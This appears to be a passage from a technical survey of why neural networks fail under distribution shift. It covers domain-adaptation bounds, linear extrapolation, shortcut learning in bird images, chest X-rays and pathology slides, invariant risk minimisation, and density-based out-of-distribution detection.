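*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) uses points on a line to show that some assumption is unavoidable. Suppose the training examples sit at the odd positions and all have the label 0, while the inputs in use sit at the even positions. Rules with a single cut-off can hardly tell the two interleaved sets apart, so the divergence is tiny. The shift is also pure covariate shift, since no point changes its label. But the labels at the even positions could all be 0 or all be 1, and nothing in the data indicates which. For any learning method and any sample size, at least one of these two possibilities leads to an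 error of at least one half, with a probability of at least one half. A small divergence is therefore not enough, even under covariate shift, and neither is a small joint error if the divergence is large. A small divergence and a small joint error together are enough, and the covariate-shift assumption then adds nothing.

The same paper warns that reweighting, a common remedy in which engineers give more weight to the training examples that most resemble the inputs in use, can increase error. It describes two tasks that the learner cannot tell apart because they differ only in the unseen labels. Reweighting cuts the error from 100 per cent to nearly zero in one task and raises it from zero to nearly 100 per cent in the other.

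### When training contained too little of what matters

The weight ratio ρ, which was 1/500 for the car that drives only at night, compares the two distributions event by event instead of through pairs of rules. Its exact definition is

ρ(ε) = the lowest value of P(E) / Q(E) over all events E with Q(E) ≥ ε.

Suppose a rule errs on at least a fraction ε of inputs in use. Those errors are themselves an event, so they must have a probability of at least ερ in training. The elimination argument then works as before with ερ in place of ε, so the classic bound becomes

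m ≥ (C · d / (ερ)) · log(1 / (δερ)).

A car might move to a region with monsoons, where flooded roads make up 1 per cent of scenes but only 0.001 per cent of its training pictures. For ε = 0.01, the flooded road is one of the events that count, so ρ is at most 0.00001/0.01 = 0.001, and lower if this ratio is smaller for another such event. The bound therefore requires at least 1,000 times as many examples as it would without the shift. With δ at 5 per cent, the logarithm raises this to about 1,900 times as many.

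These numbers of examples are sufficient, but a network may need far fewer if a flooded road resembles things it has seen often. At ρ = 0, the bound becomes infinite, and a tighter analysis would not always remove the problem. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) proves that when training can produce every possible input, however rarely, a learner choosing from a finite family of rules can eventually get the answers right. When some inputs can never appear, in some cases every learner fails for some true rule, even though training can produce infinitely many different inputs.

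### Rules that ignore most of the input

Real networks do cope with many inputs that training could never have produced, and the yellow pixel would presumably be one of them. Aaronson and colleagues explain this with sparsity. A rule is k-sparse if it depends on at most k of the n features in the input. Let f be the true rule and h the learned one, both k-sparse. The number of training examples that their theorem requires is

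m = Õ((d + k · log n) / ε).

Here ε is again the permitted error, and d is the largest VC dimension the rules can have for any fixed choice of k features. Õ means that the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The term k · log n accounts for not knowing which k features the rules use, and it stays small even when n is large. For pictures with a million pixels and a rule that uses 10 of them, it is about 138, and doubling the number of pixels adds only about 7.

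With that many examples, it is very likely that every k-sparse rule h that fits them all errs on at most a fraction ε of inputs from P. The same bound holds for h on any other distribution that matches P on the features that f or h uses, however much the two distributions differ on the remaining features.

A learned rule can fail in use even when the features that determine the right answer have the same distribution as in training. Suppose the true rule is f = x₁, and a second feature x₂ is 0 throughout training. The rule h = x₁ ⊕ x₂ fits every training example. If x₂ is always 1 in use, h is wrong every time, although the distribution of x₁ has not changed. An engineer relying on the theorem therefore has to know which features the learned rule depends on, as well as which ones the right answer depends on. Both are hard to find out for a deep network.

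Sparsity also favours green over grue, but only if the data record suitable features. Let one feature be the time t and another be e, which is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire. The rule "emeralds are green" depends on e alone, while the grue rule also needs t, so a learner limited to one feature has to choose green. Goodman's reply still applies, because the data could record, in place of e, a feature that equals e before 2030 and 1 − e afterwards. Grue would then need only that feature, and green would also need t. Aaronson and colleagues accept that their account assumes a world already divided into distinguished features, such as visual and auditory channels. They also prove a version of the theorem that rotating the features does not change, but this does not answer Goodman, because no rotation turns green into grue.

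They tried the idea on United States census data from 81,451 Californians and 58,797 Texans. They trained a simple statistical model on 80 per cent of the Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then tested it on the other 20 per cent and on the Texans. The data had 711 columns, and a penalty of adjustable strength limited how many of them the model used. The table gives the model's accuracy, averaged so that both income groups count equally.

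| Columns used (average) | Accuracy on other Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The models with 102 and 702 columns perform almost equally well when tested on Californians, but differ by more than nine percentage points in Texas. This is consistent with the theorem but does not confirm it, because the comparison covers only one pair of states and uses much simpler models than deep networks. The researchers also compared the states one column at a time, whereas the theorem concerns the columns jointly.

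### Straight lines beyond the data

Sparsity cannot help when a relevant feature goes outside its training range. The network's output there depends on the units it is built from. A very common unit, the ReLU, outputs max(0, wx + b), which is flat on one side of a bend and a sloping straight line on the other. A network of ReLUs with one input therefore computes a function made of connected straight pieces, which continues in a straight line beyond the last bend.

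In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that along any direction from the origin, the slope of a two-layer ReLU network's output approaches a constant, and the remaining difference shrinks in proportion to 1/t at distance t. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network that learns in infinitely small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks, the predictions became nearly linear almost as soon as they left the training data, and straight lines fitted them outside the training range with an R² above 0.99.

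A network that learns x² from examples between −1 and 1 can fit the curve closely there with many short straight pieces. At x = 1 the curve has height 1 and slope 2, so beyond that point the network roughly follows the line 2x − 1. It gives about 5 instead of 9 at x = 3, and about 19 instead of 100 at x = 10. More examples between −1 and 1 would bring the slope closer to 2 and the answer at x = 3 closer to 5, not 9.

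Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, ran this experiment on the range from −3 to 3 with several types of unit. With sigmoid units, whose output has an upper and a lower limit, the network's output levelled off. With GELU units, which are standard in transformers, it grew in a nearly straight line on both sides, reaching about 1,100 instead of 40,000 at x = 200. They also point out that a ReLU network gets |x| right at any distance, because the function consists of two straight pieces that a network trained on data that includes the corner can continue.

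A network needs suitable training data to extrapolate even a linear function. Xu and colleagues proved that their idealised network learns a linear function everywhere if the training examples cover every direction from the origin. When they restricted the directions in experiments, errors outside the training data became much larger. They suggest that this is one reason coincidences in the training data do harm. For example, if camels appear only in deserts, the data contain no examples in the direction "camel on grass".

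Engineers can also build the necessary nonlinear operations into the network. For example, the shortest distance to a town is the minimum, over its neighbours, of the shortest distance to the neighbour plus the length of the connecting road. A network with a built-in minimum only has to learn the addition, which is linear. Xu and colleagues found that such networks extrapolated well to unfamiliar road systems, while networks that had to learn the minimum did not.

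### Features that carry the answer

Changing the input can have the same effect as changing the network. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained two identical networks on the function sin(x) between −π and π. One received x, and the other received the pair (sin x, cos x). Both had an error of 0.3 per cent within the training range. Between π and 3π, the first network's error rose to 155.9 per cent, while the second's stayed at 0.3 per cent. The second network did not have to extrapolate, because sine and cosine repeat and its new inputs covered the same circle as its training inputs.

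The researchers gave the network the sine in order to predict the sine, so this result shows only that the knowledge has to come from somewhere. Choosing the right features is harder in another of their examples. The functions x² and 4^(x−1) are equal at x = 1 and x = 2 and differ by at most about 0.26 in between, but at x = 10 one is 100 and the other is 262,144. The researchers drew noisy examples of x² between 1 and 2. They fitted one straight line using the logarithms of both x and y, which suits a power law, and another using the logarithm of y alone, which suits an exponential. On the training range, the two fits had errors of 1.0 and 3.2 per cent. Between 2 and 10, the first had an error of 3.2 per cent and the second an error far above 9,999 per cent. The right features were not enough on their own, since a neural network that received both logarithms had an error of 83.3 per cent.

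Aguilar and colleagues also give a limit on what any test inside the training range can achieve. If two processes differ there by ε_W on average (as a root mean square), and n examples have noise of standard deviation σ, then for at least one of the processes a test identifies it correctly with a probability of at most

Φ(√n · ε_W / (2σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. With ε_W = 0.01, σ = 0.5 and 100 examples, this is 54 per cent, hardly better than tossing a coin. With 10,000 examples it is 84 per cent, so more data do help if the processes differ at all within the range. An example just outside the range can help much more. At x = 2.5, the power law gives 6.25 and the exponential gives 8, a gap nearly nine times the noise in that experiment.

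Pretraining on other data can also supply the missing knowledge. TimesFM, a model pretrained on many time series, continued the plain sine curve with an error of 8.9 per cent and no further training. But it also continued with a sine wave when the data came from a polynomial that closely matches the sine over the observed range and then diverges from it. Pretraining had biased the model towards repeating patterns, which was correct only for the sine curve.

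*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) attributes neural networks' trouble outside their training data to how little they assume about the process that generated it. A strong enough assumption makes extrapolation provably possible. *Into the danger zone* (2026) assumes that the target is holomorphic, which means so smooth that its values in one small region determine it everywhere, and derives how fast the error far outside the training data shrinks. Its methods need an estimate of where the new inputs will lie. Nothing comparable is available for a function such as one that determines whether a picture contains a pedestrian.

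### How far out real inputs lie

Real inputs seldom lie as far outside the training data as 3 lies outside the range from −1 to 1, but being outside is normal. The convex hull of a training set is the set of all weighted averages of its examples. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that with more than 100 dimensions, a new example almost surely falls outside the hull, even if it comes from the same distribution. Networks routinely classify such examples well, so lying outside the hull is a poor predictor of failure.

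Distance from the training data may matter more. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) put the extent of extrapolation in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, at about 27 per cent of the hull's diameter. For the range from −1 to 1, the same proportion would reach x = 1.54. The straight line gives 2.08 there and the right answer is 2.37, an error of 12 per cent, compared with 44 per cent at x = 3. A line is only loosely comparable to a space with thousands of dimensions, but the example suggests why straight-line extrapolation often does little damage.

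Inputs far from the training data may not produce wild answers either. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text networks on eight data sets and found that predictions drifted towards a constant as the inputs became less familiar. The constant was close to the best guess possible without looking at the input. Inputs designed to fool the network were an exception. Unfamiliar inputs match the patterns in a network's connections less well, so their signal fades from layer to layer until the fixed numbers that each layer adds dominate the output. Rocha and colleagues reconcile this drift with straight-line extrapolation by limiting the straight lines to networks whose output has no upper limit and whose layers do not rescale their signals.

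A network that falls back on a constant prediction for unfamiliar inputs is safer than one that gives confident nonsense, but the fallback is cautious only if the training makes it so. Kang, Setlur and colleagues trained some networks to predict a reward of +1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess earns −3.5 on average, so a network that falls back on the constant prediction will abstain. But if 90 per cent of the training pictures show a clear road, always answering "clear road" earns an average of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so a network trained with the same rewards would report a clear road whenever a picture was sufficiently unfamiliar.

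None of this affects the yellow pixel case. A photo with one changed pixel is about as close to the training data as a new photo can be, and a network that had learned the XOR rule would still get it wrong.

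## Shortcuts that work in training and fail in use

Gradient descent tends to find a simple rule among the many that fit a training set. This often helps, and it may help explain why very large networks work so well. It does harm when the simplest rule relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general. For example, a network trained to tell swans from bears can do well on colour alone if its training data has no polar bears, but it would then mistake a polar bear for a swan.

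### Why easy cues win

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures how simple a feature is by counting the straight pieces needed in a boundary that separates the two classes using that feature alone. If the feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, the boundary needs one piece. If the classes alternate in five bands along the feature, it needs four.

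They then built data sets in which a simple feature and a complex one both gave the answer. In one, each of the 50,000 training pictures showed a handwritten digit above a small photograph, always a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100 per cent accuracy by using only the digit. When the researchers shuffled the photographs, the networks' outputs hardly changed, but when they shuffled the digits, the outputs were unrelated to the right answer. One of the four networks reached 95.4 per cent when trained on the photographs alone, so the photographs were not too hard to learn from.

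The preference persisted even when the simple feature was less predictive. In another data set, the simple feature allowed at most 95 per cent accuracy, while each of many complex seven-band features allowed 100 per cent. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100 per cent, but those trained with it scored 94 to 95 per cent on new data and dropped to chance when the researchers scrambled that feature. Neither combining several networks nor training on deliberately perturbed inputs fixed this.

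The first steps of training explain part of the preference. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses a linear model with two cues. The true cue has strength β_c, and the shortcut has strength β_s and agrees with the label with probability α. (Strength is how large the cue's numbers are in the input.) If both weights start at zero, the first step raises the weight on the true cue in proportion to β_c and the weight on the shortcut in proportion to β_s(2α − 1). The shortcut therefore gets ahead if

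β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

A shortcut that agrees with the label 95 per cent of the time needs to be only 1.11 times as strong as the true cue for this to happen.

The true cue is at a greater disadvantage when it is a combination of inputs. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied a label that is the exclusive or (XOR) of two inputs, while a third input usually agrees with the label. XOR is the correct rule here, unlike in the cats and dogs example. Neither of the first two inputs predicts the label by itself, so the gradient hardly favours them at the start of training. The third input does predict the label, and LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that a two-layer ReLU network learns it first and exponentially fast.

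The shortcut then slows the learning of the true rule. The paper uses the logistic loss, under which each example affects the gradient in proportion to 1/(1 + eᵐ), where the margin m is large when the network is confidently right. This factor is 0.5 at m = 0 and 0.018 at m = 4. Once the shortcut gives confident right answers on most examples, those examples contribute almost nothing to further learning. According to the theorem, accuracy approaches 100 per cent on examples that follow the shortcut and zero on those that contradict it, even with roughly as much data as a network needs to learn XOR without the shortcut.

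The proof requires the exceptions to become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence for a fixed share of exceptions, but it is more encouraging, because the network eventually learns XOR, although it also keeps the shortcut.

The training method also affects how much a model relies on a shortcut. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with Muon, a newer method that learns different features at a more even pace. The models had to recognise handwritten digits in pictures where an extra pixel served as a shortcut. Gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant cue, while Muon did better when the pixel was bright, because it learned both cues at once. An engineer would therefore need to know how strong the shortcut is to choose between them.

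*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes simplicity bias as having no known generic solution and proposes one. The method trains a network, finds the directions in its weights that carry the most important features, and trains again with those directions blocked, so that the network has to learn other features. This worked in a difficult test case, but someone still has to decide which feature is the right one.

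### Birds on the wrong background

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a standard test of the problem. Its images show birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95 per cent of waterbirds appear against water and 95 per cent of landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

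A rule that uses only the background and gives its answer a probability of 95 per cent is right 95 per cent of the time. Its average loss is 0.20, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The background alone therefore removes 71 per cent of the loss, and learning to use the bird's own features can reduce it only a little further. But the rule misclassifies every waterbird on land.

The researchers' network, which had already learned from other photographs, seems to have gone through something close to this stage. They divided the pictures into four groups by bird and background and reported its accuracy on the worst group, presumably the waterbirds on land. After one pass through the training data, the network's average accuracy on test pictures, weighted to match the training set, was 93.8 per cent, but its accuracy on the worst group was only 6.7 per cent. After 300 passes, the figures were 97.3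 and 60.0 per cent.

By then the network classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 exceptions. It had probably memorised many of those exceptions, because it still misclassified 40 per cent of new pictures in the worst group, waterbirds on land. These errors add only about half a percentage point to the average error, because that group makes up 1.2 per cent of the training set.

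Sagawa and colleagues' remedy is to minimise the loss in the worst group instead of the average loss. With L_g(θ) for the average loss in group g, the aim is

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ).

During training, the program keeps a weight for each group, increases it when the group's loss is high, and scales each gradient step by the weight of the example's group. This works poorly if the network has memorised the training set, because then no group has any loss left to reduce. The researchers therefore prevented a perfect fit by stopping training early or by adding a strong penalty on large network weights.

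They compared the method with ordinary training and with showing the network all groups equally often, and tuned all three. Besides Waterbirds, they used portraits of celebrities (CelebA), where few blond people are men, and pairs of sentences (MultiNLI), where words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. The table gives the average accuracy, then the worst group's accuracy.

| Data | Ordinary training | All groups equally often | Group-robust training |
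|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Accuracy in the worst group improves greatly, while average accuracy falls by a few points at most. But someone has to know the shortcut in advance and record the group of every training example. The records don't have to be exact. When the researchers replaced sex with "wearing lipstick" in the portraits and added four irrelevant attributes, accuracy in the worst group was still 78.9 per cent, compared with 86.7 per cent for the exact groups. The Waterbirds figures also benefited from a validation set in which each kind of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds, and engineers who don't control how their data are produced will seldom have such a set.

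Later methods avoid group labels by making assumptions about what the network learns. Just Train Twice trains a network, then a second one with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. This makes sense if networks learn the shortcut first, as they do in LaBonte and Muthukumar's model. Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only the last layer, on the assumption that the network has learned the true feature but gives it too little weight. In the same model, that assumption looks doubtful when exceptions to the shortcut are extremely rare and more plausible when they make up a fixed share of the data.

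### Equal scores, different networks

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere. This can happen without a single dominant shortcut. Comparing training runs on changed inputs reveals underspecification, because the runs disagree, but it doesn't reveal a shortcut that every run has learned.

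The researchers trained copies of the same network that differed only in their random seed, then gave them stress tests, each of which measures performance on one kind of changed input. In one case, the networks graded photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. The copies did about equally well on the usual test set but varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from training. A clinic with that camera would get a better or worse network depending on the seed, and could not tell which from the usual test.

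In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained image networks of five designs on ten classes of object, varying the training settings, and then tested how useful the networks' features were for recognising other classes. Networks with nearly identical accuracy on the original classes differed markedly on the new ones. Those that did worse tended to represent each original class in fewer dimensions, as if they had kept only the information needed to separate the ten.

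This gave the researchers a warning sign that requires no new data. They applied it to 20 published network designs, each with an older version and a newer one that had higher test accuracy. Where the older version had richer features by their measures, it also did better on other data, so an engineer choosing by test accuracy would have picked the wrong version. However, the study concerns entirely new classes, which pose a different challenge from familiar classes in a new setting.

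A second approach compares the paths that predictions take through a network. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) extracts the small set of neurons and connections behind each class and scores how well it stays the same from one style of picture to another. In a test on 48 trained networks, the score's ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with the networks' true ranking on an unfamiliar style, compared with 0.58 for a standard measure of how similar the networks' activity is. The proof that the ranking will be right assumes that a more accurate network always has a higher score, which the researchers checked only by experiment.

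### X-rays that reveal the hospital

A network trained on medical images can rely on signs of which hospital an image came from, much as it can rely on the background in a photograph. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, using about 158,000 X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York and Indiana University. A network could tell NIH X-rays from Mount Sinai X-rays more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

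Knowing which hospital an X-ray came from helped predict pneumonia, because 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed it and only 1.2 per cent of the NIH ones. The researchers measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it (guessing gives 0.5). Sorting patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

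Using the hospital to help predict pneumonia is correct as long as the patients come from the same two hospitals, because a patient with a given sign is more likely to have pneumonia where the disease is more common. If a faint shadow is four times as likely with pneumonia as without it, a patient with that shadow has a 68 per cent chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai and a 5 per cent chance at NIH. When a network that has learned these two figures is used at a third hospital, its training does not determine which figure to use.

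A drop at a new hospital could have other causes, such as different patients or labelling, so the researchers also varied the shortcut directly. They selected training X-rays so that pneumonia was either equally common at both hospitals or ten times as common at one of them. With equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the training hospitals. The tenfold difference improved its performance at the training hospitals but not in Indiana. This is good evidence that the difference in disease rates caused the misleading gain. Performance at a new hospital fell significantly in only three of the five comparisons that used the hospitals' natural disease rates.

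More X-rays from the same two hospitals would not necessarily help. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. Their ideal learner chooses the rule p with the lowest

L(p) + N · D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label because the rule predicts imperfectly. For example, suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and is right 95 per cent of the time, which costs 0.29 extra bits per label. If the true rule takes 1,000 bits and is always right, it becomes the cheaper one at about 3,100 examples. If the shortcut were right only 80 per cent of the time, about 1,250 would be enough.

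When the true rule leaves some cases in doubt, such as a faint shadow, a third and still more complicated rule can predict better by working out which hospital an image came from and using that hospital's disease rate. With enough data, the better predictions outweigh the added complexity, and the learner gives up the robust rule for this one. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits, where colour was the simple shortcut and small watermarks revealed each picture's source. As the data grew, real networks switched from one rule to another much as the theory predicted.

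### Tissue slides and the laboratory's signature

The X-ray networks learned from labels, but much of today's software for diagnosing cancer from tissue slides starts with unlabelled images. A large network called an encoder, or foundation model, learns by self-supervision to turn each image into a list of features. A small classifier then learns to diagnose cancer from these features with relatively few labels. Every laboratory cuts, stains and scans tissue slightly differently. These differences recur throughout the training images, and nothing in unlabelled data indicates that the tumour matters and the stain does not.

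de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten encoders on 2,000 small images of five types of cancer from five medical centres. For each image, they looked up the 50 others with the most similar features. They divided the number that showed the same type of cancer by the number from the same centre, so a ratio above 1 means that the cancer matters more than the centre. Only one encoder, Virchow2, exceeded 1, with a ratio of 1.2. With the features of another, Phikon-v2, a simple classifier could name the centre with 99.3 per cent accuracy.

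The researchers also examined how an image's centre affected its diagnosis. They used a classifier that gives each image the most common label among its nearest neighbours. When it was wrong, they checked which centres the misleading neighbours came from. If the centre made no difference, a fifth of these neighbours would have come from the same centre as the image. For Phikon-v2, over 95 per cent of the closest ones did.

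A larger study by the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, with the company Aignostics and other partners, appeared in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. It covered 20 encoders and about 100,000 images from 34 medical centres. Classifiers could identify an image's centre from the encoders' features with 88 to 98 per cent accuracy, and every encoder had some weakness. In one example, a classifier that had learned to associate a hospital with healthy tissue confidently labelled a clearly malignant image from that hospital as normal.

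An encoder can record which hospital an image came from without doing harm, as long as the disease influences the features more. In *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) therefore measured which influence is stronger for each image. Their margin is positive if the image's features are more similar to those of the same kind of tissue from other centres than to those of different tissue from the same centre. They criticise the earlier ratio partly because the version BIFOLD used leaves out images without suitable neighbours. On one collection of 20,400 images, it left out more than half for every encoder.

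By the new measure, the centre outweighed the tissue type in 9.2 per cent of those images for the best of 20 encoders and 99.3 per cent for the worst. The encoders did better on two other collections, but in all three, the centre outweighed the tissue type in the worst tenth of images for every encoder. In the first collection, an encoder trained on ordinary photographs had a higher median margin than 11 of the 20 trained on tissue, although it was slightly worse at recognising tumours. Encoders with higher margins also lost less accuracy when the researchers trained classifiers on data that contained a shortcut, so the margin is relevant to actual diagnoses.

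Some researchers have tried to correct the problem by adjusting the colours of the images to a common standard or by removing differences between centres from the features afterwards. According to BIFOLD, such corrections can reduce the errors substantially but do not eliminate them. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate cancer, reports that the same study found performance still dropped between centres even when both kinds of correction were used together.

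Others change the encoder. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) trains ten encoders further to make them more robust. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on with strongly altered images and found fewer traces of the source data set in the resulting features. The developers of the *Atlas 2* encoder (2026) report that it is the most robust so far. Aignostics helped to develop both this encoder and the benchmark from the BIFOLD study, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

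All these studies document wrong answers on stored images. None followed patients to see whether anyone received the wrong treatment. Harm to patients is therefore an inference, and it depends on whether a hospital uses such a classifier, whether disease and hospital were linked in its training data, and whether a pathologist notices the mistake. Such a link is plausible, since a specialist cancer centre will contribute more malignant tissue than a general hospital.

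### Keeping only what holds everywhere

If the data come from several hospitals, one can try to keep only the features that relate to the disease in the same way at all of them. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a training method in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (IRM). Let Φ be the part of the network that computes features, w the classifier that uses them, and R_e the average loss in environment e, for example one hospital. The objective is to

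minimise Σ R_e(w ∘ Φ) over all environments e, provided that w is the best classifier for Φ in each environment separately.

The main example used handwritten digits in two colours. The network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but the researchers had flipped a quarter of the labels, so a digit's shape agreed with its label 75 per cent of the time. Colour agreed with the label 90 per cent of the time in one training environment and 80 per cent in the other, so ordinary training favours colour. In the test environment, colour agreed with the label only 10 per cent of the time.

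The condition on w excludes colour because the best classifier would have to be 90 per cent confident in one environment and 80 per cent in the other. With shape, 75 per cent is right in both. This condition is hard to enforce exactly, so the practical version replaces it with a penalty,

Σ [R_e(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w R_e(w · Φ)‖²], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

The penalty is zero if making all the predictions slightly more or less confident would not reduce the loss in any environment. In the test environment, IRM's predictions were correct 66.9 per cent of the time, compared with 17.1 per cent for ordinary training.

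Invariant risk minimization (IRM) depends on the shortcut changing between training environments. If every hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, signs of that machine may predict pneumonia equally well everywhere, and IRM's objective would not penalize a model for using them. IRM may also need many environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that in a linear model, when there are no more environments than dimensions of misleading features, IRM can select a solution that uses only the misleading features. In the nonlinear case, they showed that a network can nearly satisfy the objective and still behave like an ordinarily trained network on sufficiently different data.

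The idea behind IRM can also fail when researchers build it into another method. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (Zhou, Bi and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that arranges the features of each class into its own compact, well-separated region. On Waterbirds, an encoder trained this way recognised only 10.9 per cent of waterbirds on land. The researchers then required the same arrangement to be the best one in every training environment, and proved that features based entirely on a shortcut can meet this requirement, even when the shortcut is more reliable in some environments than in others. If the shortcut's link to the class then reverses, the classifier can get almost every answer wrong, even though a perfectly reliable feature was available. The proof applies to this combination, not to IRM itself.

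*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common test for comparing specialised methods with ordinary training. It contains seven collections of images, each from several sources. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz left out one source at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the one left out. To make the comparison fair, they gave every method the same kind of network and the same opportunity for tuning. Carefully tuned ordinary training matched the specialised methods, none of which beat it by more than one percentage point on average.

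On the coloured digits, IRM had a clear advantage when the researchers could use performance on the test environment to choose the settings, but almost none when they could use only the training environments. Choosing settings by test performance gives a method information that it would not have in real use. Zhou and colleagues call IRM and a related method "widely successful", which is hard to reconcile with these results.

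The DomainBed results are compatible with the gains from group-robust training on Waterbirds. In Waterbirds, researchers knew the shortcut and labelled it, and the training data included some exceptions to it, whereas most DomainBed collections contain many differences between sources that nobody has listed. The DomainBed comparison suggests that a new method should beat a well-tuned ordinary network before anyone credits it with robustness.

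*Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* examines the same question in pathology. Using slides from several centres, it tests how much of the performance gap between centres a better encoder closes and how much requires an explicit invariance objective. According to the paper, encoders trained on data from many laboratories should be more robust from the start, but their performance still varied appreciably from site to site in an independent benchmark it cites. The study therefore compares its own invariance objective with unmodified pathology encoders and a matched network trained on ordinary photographs.

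## Recognising inputs unlike the training data

A network that misreads slides from an unfamiliar hospital would do much less harm if it flagged them and left them to a pathologist. Engineers call flagging such inputs out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. The system does not have to work out what an unfamiliar input shows, but detection is still difficult because the training data normally contain no unfamiliar inputs. The system has to learn to tell the two kinds apart from familiar examples alone.

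### Density models and house numbers

The natural unsupervised approach is a density model, a network that assigns a probability density p(x) to every possible input x. Training raises the density of the training examples, and because the total probability is fixed, the density elsewhere must fall. The system can then refuse any input whose density is below a threshold.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this with Glow, a model that turns pictures into Gaussian noise through reversible steps, so one can compute the density exactly. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers from SVHN. New CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Each picture consists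 of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so the model rated the house numbers as more likely by an average of about 3,300 bits per picture. Any likelihood threshold that accepts most CIFAR-10 pictures also accepts the house numbers.

Models trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave a higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing, and two other types of density model had the same fault. Neither averaging five models nor stopping training early helped. The fault occurred in only one direction, as a model trained on house numbers correctly gave a lower likelihood to CIFAR-10 pictures than to house numbers. The CIFAR-10 model gave its best score, 0.589, to pictures of a single colour.

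Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by simple image statistics. Suppose the density model is one bell curve with mean μ and variance s². New data with mean m and variance v then have an average log-density of

−½ · log(2πs²) − (v + (m − μ)²) / (2s²).

If the means are equal, data with less variance score higher, because they lie closer to the peak. The researchers derived a similar formula for a simplified version of Glow. With the variances they measured in the three colour channels, the average log-likelihood of the house numbers exceeds that of CIFAR-10 by about

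(1/(2σ²)) · [α₁²(61.9 − 49.6) + α₂²(59.2 − 52.7) + α₃²(68.1 − 53.6)],

where the α's depend on the network's weights and σ² is the variance of the Gaussian noise. All three differences are positive and squares cannot be negative, so the house numbers win whatever weights the network has learned. In the paper's phrase, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The explanation also predicts that greyer pictures should score higher, and they did when the researchers pulled the pixel values towards mid-grey. The formula is a crude approximation that assumes equal means, but it accounts for the one-way pattern.

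### The most probable picture never turns up

A high density does not make an input a likely one. Suppose each of the 3,072 numbers in a picture is an independent draw from a standard Gaussian. The log-density is then

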